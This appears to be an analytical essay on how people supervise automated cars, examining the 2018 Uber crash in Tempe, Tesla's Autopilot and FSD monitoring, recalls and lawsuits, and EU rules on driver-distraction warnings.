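Uber had added its own sensors and software to the car, a Volvo XC90. On a mapped route, the software did all the driving, including turns and lane changes. Vasquez had to watch the road and the software's behaviour, and take over in an emergency. Uber told operators to keep their hands hovering above the steering wheel and one foot above the brake pedal. They also had to mark unusual events on a tablet in the middle of the dashboard.

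Steering or pressing a pedal switched the automation off, so an operator on an uneventful stretch of road made no inputs. Vasquez last had to use the controls 19 minutes before the crash, when the software briefly disengaged. A log of inputs could not have distinguished a careful operator from an inattentive one during those 19 minutes, so her gaze was the main evidence of how she was doing her job.

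Vasquez had completed Uber's three-week training, which prepared operators for jaywalking pedestrians and included practice with motorised dummies. She had since supervised the car on 73 trips around the same 11.2-mile loop. Uber banned operators from using phones and classed phone use among the most serious offences.

### The last six seconds

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, but it kept changing its classification of her:

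| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Nothing detected yet | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects a "vehicle" outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies it as an unknown object, standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies it as a bicycle, soon predicted to travel along the next lane | Looking down |
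| 1.5 | Reclassifies it as an unknown object and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision with a bicycle and holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Impact at 39 miles per hour | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

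Uber's software predicted an object's path from its type and its previous positions. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded those positions. Herzberg was walking across the road, but the software kept reclassifying her and discarding the positions that would have shown this, so it treated her as standing still or moving along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

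Uber had also limited the software's braking because its engineers worried that false detections would cause violent, unnecessary stops. In an emergency, the software waited one second, without alerting the operator, in case the danger proved false or the operator took over. If its maximum permitted braking could not then prevent the collision, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to soften the impact. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help, so the design relied on Vasquez to see Herzberg for herself.

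The Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic brakes were off. Uber and Volvo considered them incompatible with Uber's software, partly because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its braking system on. In the simulations, the car avoided her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also found on a test track that a standard XC90 avoided a dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. After the crash, Uber ended the interference by changing the frequency of its radars.

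### Whether an attentive operator could have stopped

The car was still leaving a curve when the software first detected Herzberg, and drivers in a curve do not usually scan beyond their own lane. The NTSB therefore also measured from the point where the car reached the straight, 3.9 seconds and 243 feet before impact. It calculated that an operator who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time.

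This probably understates the margin. The NTSB seems to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time left before impact, but a car braking steadily to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover at constant speed. At 44 miles per hour, or 64.5 feet per second, the figures are:

stopping distance = ½ × 64.5 × 2.1 = 68 feet

time to notice and react = (243 − 68) / 64.5 = 2.7 seconds

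It is less certain how early an attentive operator would have noticed Herzberg. Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere" on the dimly lit street, the television station KTNV reported. In the car's video, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited at night found the road much brighter than it looked on video, and a police officer driving the same car could see a stand-in 637 feet from the impact site. But the officer was driving at 5 miles per hour and knew somebody would be there. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have avoided the crash or softened the impact. This is reasonable, because she would not have needed to see Herzberg from anywhere near 637 feet away to do so.

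### What the camera recorded

The car spent 39 minutes on public roads and was moving for 31.5 of them. Vasquez spent 34 per cent of that moving time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and occurred on the section of road where the crash happened 23.5 minutes later. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Seven of those looks lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds.

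The camera footage did not show what she was looking at. Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash. If that had been true, her downward gaze would have been part of her job. But the tablet's log showed no interaction after the software re-engaged 19 minutes earlier, and records from a video service showed that her account was streaming a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., a minute after the crash. Because the streaming record alone could not show that anyone was watching, investigators needed it together with the camera footage and the tablet log to show that she was neglecting her work.

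### Uber's oversight of its operators

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, ready to take over, while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. After a tablet simplified note-taking, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two operators, according to Fortune (2019).

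The NTSB pointed out that a second person could have spotted hazards and reminded the first of their duties. A lone operator also had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet. Removing the second operator probably also weakened discipline because Uber usually reviewed recordings from the inward-facing cameras only after somebody had reported a possible infraction, and the second operator had been best placed to do so.

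Uber could not document how often it made these checks. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the checks identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, and Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Its managers therefore knew before the crash that some operators used their phones while supervising. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed a recording of Vasquez. She had no disciplinary record and had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which required anyone to check whether she watched the road.

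When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the person at the wheel looks away for several seconds, and sends a report to a supervisor. With a three-second limit, the chime would have sounded about three seconds before the impact in Tempe, leaving Vasquez roughly two seconds to start braking, but a five-second limit would have been too long. The reports are probably more valuable than the chime, because they could have revealed her habit of looking away well before that evening.

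### The NTSB's conclusions

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failures by Uber:

- inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
- ineffective oversight of its operators
- inadequate measures against automation complacency

The NTSB attributed all three to a poor safety culture. Uber's test division had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB also listed as contributing factors Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing.

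The NTSB determines the "probable cause" of a crash but does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. Although it put the operator first in its explanation of the Tempe crash, it addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations: Uber, the state of Arizona, the federal road-safety regulator and an association of state vehicle administrators. This is sensible for an agency trying to prevent future crashes, since a company can change how it supervises hundreds of operators.

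The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Video shows directly that she monitored less than her job required, which is better evidence than in many of the investigations Dekker criticised. The evidence for why she did so is weaker. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, pointed to her 73 successful trips around the loop. He also accused Uber's managers of complacency because they had removed the second person when testing seemed to be going well.

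### The prosecution

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, two and a half years after the crash. The charge carried a minimum prison sentence of one year. On 28 July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). Judge David Garbarino accepted the plea agreement and sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to The Independent. The offence was an undesignated felony, which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

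Because Vasquez pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide how closely an operator in her position could be expected to watch the road. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such circumstances. But her job was to watch the road rather than wait for an alarm, and an operator who was watching would have had a few seconds to react.

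Uber settled with Herzberg's family and had to answer federal investigators' questions, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state eight days after the crash. Chiodo and colleagues therefore overstate the contrast between Vasquez and Uber when they write that both criminal and civil liability fell on Vasquez and that the law did not hold the company accountable in any form. But the consequences for Uber differed in kind from a criminal conviction. A criminal court decides whether a particular defendant is guilty, whereas a civil jury can divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer, as one later did in the Benavides case against Tesla.

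### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares an operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense. Elish developed the idea before the Tempe crash and first posted the paper in April 2016.

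One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because misleading instrument readings led them to believe there was too much water in the system. News coverage focused on their mistakes. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to explanations that stop there, because designers, managers and regulators had created the conditions for those mistakes. Her argument can therefore apply to Vasquez even if Vasquez was at fault, as long as Vasquez's share of the blame was out of proportion to her control.

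Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the machine's operators largely escaped blame. In Tempe, television stations repeatedly showed Vasquez looking down just before the crash. Within days, the police chief said that Uber would likely not be at fault and that he would not rule out charges against her. The NTSB's first report on the software failures came two months later.

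The moral crumple zone fits this crash less well on the question of control. The operators at Three Mile Island were following misleading instruments, while Vasquez had a clear view through the windscreen and a working brake pedal. She had enough control to prevent the collision, although she had no say in the software's braking rules, the disabled Volvo system or the removal of the second operator. The official account also didn't treat the technology as faultless, since the NTSB described its failures in detail. The concept describes who was punished after the crash better than it describes what caused it.

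Chiodo and colleagues call Vasquez a scapegoat, but they say their general argument does not apply to seriously negligent operators. Streaming a television show while supervising a test car could well count as serious negligence. They add that designers are still responsible for safeguards against such behaviour, and Uber already had cameras that could have provided one.

### The duty to watch

Vasquez had accepted a job that consisted mainly of watching the road, and she had learned about the phone ban in training. Arizona law also generally forbade drivers to watch video. The case against her does not depend on hindsight, because she breached her duty many times before Herzberg came into view and would have breached it even if the car had returned safely.

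The usual reasons why monitoring declines give Vasquez only a partial defence. She had been driving for about 45 minutes, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. The show started about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so her inattention did not begin after a long, tedious watch. She also chose her own distraction, whereas researchers assigned the distracting tasks in the complacency experiments.

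Yet the duty may have been unrealistic. Uber let operators drive for up to four and a half hours before a compulsory break, a limit it later cut to two hours. An operator who obeyed every rule might have kept her eyes on the road in the fourth hour and still missed Herzberg because her mind had wandered. Footage from the same camera would then have supported her defence, even though Herzberg would still have died.

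As in the drone example, the gaze record does not show whether Vasquez could have kept watching, but recordings of other operators on the same loop would have helped. The main fault would lie with the job's design if most of them had also spent a third of their time looking down, whereas Vasquez would look unusually careless if hardly any had. The 18 operators whom Uber caught are not enough to decide this, because Uber rarely checked and usually did so after a complaint.

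Random checks would also have made Vasquez's habit much easier to discover, if she behaved similarly on earlier shifts. A supervisor who watched ten random minutes of a trip like her last would have seen her look down for more than three minutes on average. Uber employed 16 supervisors in Tempe for its 254 operators, so checking every operator this way once a month would have taken each supervisor less than three hours a month.

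## Driver monitoring in Tesla cars, 2016 to 2026

Uber trained Vasquez and paid her to supervise a test car. Private owners of cars with Level 2 automation do similar work without the training. These cars steer and control their own speed, but the driver must supervise at all times. Tesla sells two Level 2 systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, and Tesla intended it mainly for highways. FSD also steers on city streets.

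The driver's duties remain the same when either system is on. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) cites guidance from the engineering body SAE that a Level 2 driver must brake, accelerate and steer just as if the system were off. Drivers cannot follow this literally and still use the system. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes a more workable duty to keep hands and attention on the task and intervene when safety requires it. A car can detect hands fairly easily but can only estimate attention, and for years Tesla mainly checked for hands.

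### From the steering wheel to a cabin camera

Tesla's original check measured torque, the slight turning force a driver's hands apply to the steering wheel. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, examined this check in an investigation that began in 2016. Before the investigation ended, Tesla added a "strike out" rule that could disable Autopilot for the rest of the drive if the driver was unresponsive. NHTSA closed the case without identifying a safety defect.

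Court and recall documents show how the warnings escalated in later years:

1. When the driver switched on Autosteer, a message told them to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over.
2. If the car did not detect their hands, it showed a visual alert.
3. If the driver did not respond, a chime sounded.
4. After several chimes, the driver "struck out" and lost Autopilot until the next drive.
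5. Under the recall of December 2023, drivers who repeatedly failed to supervise could also have their use of Autosteer suspended.

Since 2024, Tesla has monitored drivers mainly with a cabin camera that tracks their faces and eyes, Digital Trends reports. According to the owner's manual, this monitoring does not work in poor light or when the camera cannot see the driver's eyes.

Like pressure on a dead man's pedal, torque on the wheel is evidence only that the driver is present. Torque can also be missing when a driver is watching the road closely but holding the wheel too lightly, so its absence is weak evidence of inattention. The camera is a clear improvement for one common problem, because it can detect a driver looking down at a phone. But the experiments with gauges laid over the tracking display suggest that it cannot show whether a driver who faces the road has noticed the stopped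 truck ahead. Some drivers also deliberately defeat both checks, and the record then wrongly shows that they were attentive.

### Crashes with hands on the wheel

In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit emergency vehicles stopped on highways. *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (NHTSA, 2022) gives the investigation's first detailed findings, which cover 16 such crashes. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds before impact.

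NHTSA had data on the driver's actions in 11 of the crashes. In all 11, the car had detected hands on the wheel, but the driver took no evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Nine of the cars gave no alert about the driver's engagement until the last minute before impact, and four gave none at all during that use of Autopilot. The drivers had apparently satisfied the check without noticing a fire engine or police car with its lights on.

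NHTSA also found that drivers had their hands on the wheel in the final second before 37 of 43 crashes of various kinds. This is weaker evidence, because some drivers may have grabbed the wheel when they saw the crash coming.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) extends the analysis to 956 crashes in which somebody initially alleged that Autopilot was on. NHTSA set aside about half because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or the crash was unrelated. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. Thirteen of those 211 crashes were fatal, and 14 people died.

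For 109 frontal crashes, NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an engaged driver:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

Five seconds is a long time even at highway speed. A car at 70 miles per hour travels 513 feet in five seconds. If it can brake as hard as the NTSB assumed for Uber's car, it needs about 172 feet to stop, which leaves the driver 3.3 seconds to notice and react. In a group of 135 incidents, 82 per cent of drivers either never braked or braked less than a second before the crash.

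These figures are good evidence that many of the drivers were not watching the road. They cannot show how common inattention was among all Autopilot users, because drivers who looked up in time do not appear in a sample of crashes. They also do not show that the same people would have watched the road in an ordinary car.

NHTSA put much of the blame on the design. The drivers had met Tesla's monitoring criteria and still crashed, so NHTSA judged the criteria too weak. It called Tesla an outlier among makers of Level 2 systems for combining a weak check on drivers with loose limits on what the system would do. It also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged people to trust the car too much.

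Tesla's steering design could also discourage drivers from steering while Autopilot was on. Other systems that NHTSA tested let a driver adjust the steering and then resumed automatically, whereas Autopilot resisted the driver and switched Autosteer off. A Tesla driver therefore had to apply enough force to the wheel to pass the hand check, but not enough to switch Autosteer off. NHTSA counted 111 crashes in which drivers seemed to have switched Autosteer off by accident. In the 55 that it studied in detail, the cruise control stayed on, and 43 of the cars crashed within five seconds.

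### The 2023 recall

On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, every US car it had built with Autosteer up to that month. The defect was that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla fixed it with a software update that made alerts more prominent, simplified switching Autosteer on and off, and added checks for use away from highways and near traffic signals. The update also began suspending Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to supervise it.

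NHTSA argued in 2022 that a driver's misuse of a system can be treated as a defect, because a manufacturer must design for behaviour it can foresee, particularly when its system depends on a person to supervise. A company can be at fault for selling a system that makes drivers likely to look away and hardly checks whether they do, even if the driver is also at fault for looking away.

Tesla said in its recall report that it did not concur with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars voluntarily to resolve the investigation. But when NHTSA closed the case in April 2024, its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) described the agency's findings as in line with Tesla's conclusion that the controls could be insufficient in certain circumstances. NHTSA went further and found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

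NHTSA opened a review of the remedy on the same day. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update, none with a reported injury, and cites concerns from the agency's preliminary tests. Tesla had told the agency that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part, so it is unlikely to help the inattentive drivers who need it most.

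The 20 crashes alone do not show that the remedy failed, since even an effective remedy would leave some crashes and the document gives no mileage from which to calculate a rate. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that 2,007,492 cars, or nearly 99 per cent, had the update by January 2026, but this does not show whether their drivers watched the road more. Unlike European rules, the recall report does not specify how many seconds a driver may look away, so an outsider has no fixed standard against which to test the remedy.

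### Tesla's safety claims

Tesla publishes crash rates for driving with and without Autopilot, usually as miles driven per crash in which an airbag or similar device deployed. If cars crash less often with Autopilot on, the system may save lives overall even though some users stop paying attention. NHTSA's crash analysis does not rule this out, because the agency was looking for a defect and did not estimate how many crashes Autopilot had prevented.

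NHTSA's assessment of the data casts doubt on the rates. Tesla learns of a crash remotely only if the car has a phone signal and its antenna survives. Tesla mostly receives data on crashes in which an airbag or similar device fired, and airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of the crashes that US police record. NHTSA found crashes on Autopilot that Tesla had not learned of through its remote data.

Missing crashes would not necessarily bias a comparison between Teslas with Autopilot on and off if Tesla misses the same share of crashes in both groups, but they would badly distort a comparison between Tesla's count and all crashes recorded by the police.

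A further difficulty is that people use Autopilot mostly where driving is easier. Suppose that Teslas have one serious crash per 5 million miles on highways and one per million miles on other roads, whether or not Autopilot is on. If drivers use Autopilot only on highways and drive manually half the time on each kind of road, the rates per million miles would be:

Autopilot: 0.2

manual: (0.2 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.6

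Autopilot would then appear three times as safe even if it made no difference to safety. A fair comparison would have to match roads, weather, drivers and the age of the cars.

Tesla could have more reported crashes than its rivals without having more crashes. Most of the rival manufacturers NHTSA questioned learn of crashes mainly when customers file claims, so Tesla's remote reporting may reveal crashes that a rival would never hear of. NHTSA accepted that counts alone were a poor basis for comparison, and said it had also relied on how long the hazards were visible and what the drivers did.

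### The investigation of FSD in poor visibility

NHTSA's largest Tesla investigation in 2026 is an engineering analysis of FSD, opened on 18 March and covering an estimated 3,203,754 cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) examines whether the car detects when glare, dust or something similar has impaired its cameras, and whether it warns the driver in time. The investigation does not establish that the cabin camera fails to detect inattentive drivers.

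NHTSA's investigation began with nine crashes, one of them fatal. In those the agency had reviewed, the car either did not detect that its cameras' view was impaired or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine.

These crashes still matter for what drivers can fairly be held accountable for. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a July 2026 letter to Tesla, NHTSA wrote that drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they needed to intervene. A driver looking straight at a foggy road can see the fog but can't tell how much of the road the car's cameras can make out. A cabin camera would record this driver as attentive, but the driver may still lack what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access.

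### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S on Autopilot along Card Sound Road, a rural two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour there, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and travelling at 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

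McGee told the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking." He later acknowledged that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at his speed. His inattention was evident without a gaze record. The dispute was over whether it made him the only one at fault.

Tesla argued that it did. McGee had accepted that he was responsible for driving safely and reacting to stop signs, even with Autopilot on. The instructions in the owner's manual were to use Autosteer only on highways and to stay fully attentive. Tesla could also point out that people drop phones in ordinary cars, and that other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Mary Cummings, the engineer who wrote about the moral buffer and one of the plaintiffs' experts, conceded that it would be speculative to say McGee would have left his phone alone if Autopilot had not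 been available.

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo argued that the car had made McGee's inattention more likely and more dangerous. Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* lists the three design defects they alleged:

- A driver who had lost Autopilot for ignoring warnings could restore it almost immediately.
- Autopilot worked on roads for which Tesla had not designed it.
- The car detected obstacles but neither alerted McGee nor braked.

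They also argued that Tesla had not adequately warned drivers of the risks. They cited evidence that McGee believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle.

The evidence for the third alleged defect was mixed. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. But about 66 seconds before the crash it had shown McGee a visual alert that its cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator, and the parties disagreed about whether this also disabled emergency braking. The plaintiffs' own expert had not concluded that the emergency brakes should have come on. The car showed another visual alert when Autopilot aborted, 1.65 seconds before impact, but McGee was looking at the floor.

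The strongest evidence about monitoring came from the car's record of warnings. In the roughly three months McGee had owned the car, he had struck out 23 times, about once every four days. Afterward he often stopped briefly, then resumed using Autopilot. On the final drive he had already struck out once and was one chime away from striking out again when he crashed.

This record counts against McGee, who had received far more warnings than most people would need. It also counts against Tesla, which had recorded the same pattern but did not further restrict his use of Autopilot or give him any training. Its software had identified him as inattentive 23 times, and the consequence each time was a short interruption. Uber was less likely to know about Vasquez, since nobody there seems to have watched her recordings.

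In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom let the main claims go to trial but dismissed claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. At this stage she had to decide only whether a reasonable jury could find for the plaintiffs. She reasoned that McGee's admitted carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

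The victims' conduct probably also mattered. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla. A jury can leave a driver to bear the loss if it thinks he brought the crash on himself, but Benavides Leon and Angulo were standing beside a parked car and had done nothing wrong.

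### How the jury reached $243 million

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, as The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026) reports. That leaves 67 per cent for McGee, who was not a defendant at the trial. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* puts the whole verdict at $329 million. This included $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for its own conduct, so about $129 million was compensation for the victims' losses. Tesla had to pay its share of the compensation and all of the punitive damages:

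0.33 × $129 million + $200 million = about $243 million

Tesla therefore owed nearly three quarters of the total, although the jury assigned it a third of the fault. That percentage applies only to the compensation, of which McGee's share was about $86 million. The jury also set a single percentage for several alleged failings, so it is unclear how much it blamed the driver monitoring.

Tesla asked the court to overturn the verdict or reduce the damages. Tesla (2025) argued that the car was not defective, that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries and that Florida law did not allow punitive damages in this case. It also argued that state law capped punitive damages at three times the compensation awarded against Tesla itself, which it put at $42.3 million. That cap would have cut the punitive damages from $200 million to about $127 million and the total to $169 million. A cap of three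 times the full compensation would have been well above $200 million. Under Tesla's reading, a finding that the driver was mostly to blame would therefore reduce the punitive damages as well as Tesla's share of the compensation.

Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial.

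Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups support the appeal, arguing that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). The plaintiffs responded in September that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that Autopilot had misled McGee. On 9 November, Curley reported that Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, rather than any defect, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeal could still change both the split of fault and the damages.

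### The Mendoza settlement and the Fairfield crash

Tesla settled another case that might have gone to a second jury, in which the driver's record looked much better than McGee's. Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died in February 2023 when his Model S, on Autopilot, hit a fire truck that was blocking a California highway with its lights flashing. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* reports that Autopilot had been on for about 12 minutes and that he had generally kept contact with the steering wheel.

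His family argued that Tesla had misrepresented what Autopilot could do, and the judge found the name "plausibly misleading". Tesla argued that he had ignored the manual and the car's warnings. The two sides settled in September 2026, before a trial set for 26 October, and have not disclosed the terms. Tesla says the settlement is not an admission of liability, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. The settlement is not evidence for either side's account, and because of it no jury decided how much weight a driver's hands on the wheel should carry as a defence.

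Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, another Tesla drove through a closed section of highway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The 22-year-old driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. According to Digital Trends, investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, and his statement was the main evidence so far.

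If FSD was on and he was asleep, the car's logs should help to show whether the monitoring failed to detect that he was asleep or gave warnings that did not wake him. Warnings that did not wake him would raise the question of what a car should do when nobody responds. CN's alerters stopped the train in that situation. If the logs show that FSD was off, the crash is not evidence about Tesla's monitoring of FSD drivers.

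Other drivers have apparently slept in moving Teslas. A US congressman has cited 43 videos of this, and police in Ottawa charged a driver in November 2026. Videos and charges show that this happens but not how often, because people don't usually film drivers who stay awake.

Tesla may be warning drivers less. According to SlashGear's *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel*, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, claimed that version 14.3.3 of FSD "nags" drivers less. When asked in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using FSD, he had answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Texting while driving is illegal in nearly every US state.

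Fewer alerts could mean either better or weaker monitoring. A better camera system could stop alerting drivers who are watching the road while still catching those who are not, and drivers who receive fewer false alarms may take the rest more seriously. But Tesla could also reduce alerts by letting people look away for longer. To tell which happened, researchers would need to count how often each version misses drivers known to be looking away. The change also affects the use of alerts as evidence. McGee's 23 strikeouts were informative because the 2019 car issued them under a particular rule, and a driver with the same habits might have a cleaner record under a more lenient one.

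### What a pedal record shows

On 19 June 2026, a Model 3 left the road in Katy, Texas, and crashed through the front wall of a house, killing Martha Avila, who was 76. The driver, Michael Butler, told the sheriff's office that an automated driving system had been engaged. Avila's family sued Butler and Tesla within a week (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*).

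The NTSB later found that Butler had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. His statement and this finding can both be true, because Autopilot may have been on when he overrode it with the pedal.

In such a case, investigators can assign responsibility by using logs to separate the driver's commands from the software's. If the pedal was fully down, Butler commanded the acceleration, and a claim that Autopilot accelerated into the house by itself is hard to sustain. This inference is much stronger than any an investigator could draw from torque on the wheel, because the pedal record is direct evidence of what the driver did rather than a proxy for attention.

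The log does not show why the driver pressed the accelerator. A driver may mistake it for the brake or misunderstand how the car will respond. The log would look the same in either case, though a court might judge the two mistakes differently. The log also does not show whether the car should have been designed to limit acceleration with a house ahead.

Pressing the accelerator does not always stop Autopilot from controlling the car. McGee was also pressing the pedal, but by less than 20 per cent of its travel, and Autopilot kept steering. The jury still assigned Tesla a third of the fault. In a 2020 crash in Saratoga, California, by contrast, the driver's use of the accelerator put Autopilot into override before the car hit two vehicles at up to 110 miles per hour. InsideEVs reports that the car had warned him repeatedly because it did not detect his hands, and that the NTSB closed the case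 without taking action.

Manufacturers collect and hold much of this evidence, although they may be defendants in the case. For some of the 956 crashes, NHTSA relied on Tesla's written accounts because it lacked video or logs. In the FSD investigation, Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying every relevant crash. Drivers who want to show that they were watching, or that the car gave no warning, may need records that only the company can supply.

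## European rules that measure driver attention in seconds

In Europe, almost every new car must now warn a driver who looks down for more than a few seconds, whether or not the car can steer itself. The European Commission sets the time limit for ordinary driving. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle regulations many countries apply, sets another limit for cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. Euro NCAP, a consumer programme that gives cars safety ratings, runs voluntary tests that are stricter in some respects.

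### The EU distraction warning

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) divide everything a driver might look at into three areas, measured from the point where the driver's eyes should be:

- Area 1 is the roof and anything inside the car more than 55 degrees to the left or right of straight ahead. (The text calls it the "overlap" of the two, but seems to mean both.)
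- Area 2 is the windscreen and windows, with a margin of 10 degrees around them.
- Area 3 is everything else that lies more than 30 degrees below eye level, such as the driver's lap.

The car only has to warn drivers who look into Area 3. At 50 kilometres per hour (31 miles per hour) or faster, it must warn them after 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 kilometres per hour, it may wait 6 seconds. If a manufacturer has told the authorities that certain conditions will hamper the system, it can add 1.5 seconds in those conditions. The warning has to include a sound or a vibration, since a driver looking at their lap may not see a light on the dashboard.

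Unlike the US formula for locomotive alerters, these limits let the distance travelled before an alarm vary with speed. A car at 49 km/h covers about 82 metres in 6 seconds. In 3.5 seconds, it covers about 49 metres at 50 km/h and 126 metres at 130 km/h.

The car does not have to warn a driver who turns round to a child in the back seat (Area 1) or stares at a crash on the other carriageway (Area 2), however long the driver looks. Manufacturers may extend Area 3 or add warnings of their own, but the compulsory warnings mainly cover the downward look of someone using a phone.

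These requirements have applied to new models since 7 July 2024 and to all new vehicles since 7 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026). Small-series manufacturers have two more years. The UN's vehicle forum adopted a regulation based on the EU rule in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025). Similar limits may therefore spread to other countries.

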